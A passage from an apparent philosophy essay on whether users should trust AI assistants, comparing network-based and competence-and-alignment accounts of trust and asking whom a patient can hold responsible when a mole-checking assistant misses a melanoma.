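Song also thinks that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which software lacks, and concludes that we should look at the whole network around an AI system, including its designers, the company that sells it, and legal and social institutions. For the AI to be trustworthy, the technology has to be reliable and the other agents involved have to be trustworthy. This account handles the private clinics' version of the assistant better than Simion and Kelp's does, because the people behind that version are not acting out of goodwill towards patients, however reliably it brings in referrals. But the condition is demanding. It is unclear whether one dishonest supplier in a hundred makes the whole network untrustworthy, and a patient has little chance of judging the goodwill of people she will never meet.

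In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues also spread trust over a network, but they apply the word "trust" to AI by analogy. They distinguish trust between people from trustworthiness, which extends that trust to artefacts, and from reliability, the procedural safety that lawyers prefer to discuss. They want regulation to cover everyone involved in creating an AI system, and even those who produce the information it uses. For the mole-checking assistant, that would include the dermatologists who labelled its training photographs. Their network is therefore wider than the one Song explicitly describes, but they do not offer as clear a test of whether it is trustworthy.

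Both accounts describe well the many people a user depends on. They are less help to someone with a complaint, because when a whole network shares responsibility, there may in practice be nobody who has to answer. The patient needs to know whom to write to, and that person needs the power to act on the complaint.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, give a more usable answer. They identify two main targets of trust, assistants and their developers, and ask whether each can do what users expect (competence) and whether each fits users' values and interests (alignment). In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may be competent, and it is doing what its developer intended. The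 fault is in the developer's alignment with the user, so appealing to the assistant would be pointless.

The distinction helps direct a complaint. If the assistant missed the melanoma because the photograph was blurred, the remedy may be a better warning. If the manufacturer never tested it on growing moles, the problem is the manufacturer's competence. If the manufacturer knew about the weakness and kept quiet to protect sales, only someone with power over the manufacturer can deal with the problem.

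Users can seldom tell these cases apart, since developers know far more about their products than users do. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices, and third-party oversight. They all worked for Google or Google DeepMind, so they deserve credit for not asking users to take a developer's good intentions on trust. They also accept that good evidence reduces the need for trust, because a user with strong guarantees is less vulnerable.

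Some evidence suggests that users consider who is behind a system. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a case study of people who used a real computer vision app, found that the many factors influencing their trust included the developers' reputation and the users' own ability to assess the app's outputs. Reputation is different from accountability, though, because a widely admired company may still have no one who reads complaints.

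The doctor is still the easiest person for the patient to hold responsible, since she has a name, a licence and a duty of care. Blaming her is fair if she had a reasonable chance of catching the mistake. If she had ten minutes, no training in dermatology and no notice of the last update, blaming her punishes someone who could not have prevented the error, and the version of the system that made the error remains in use in every other practice.
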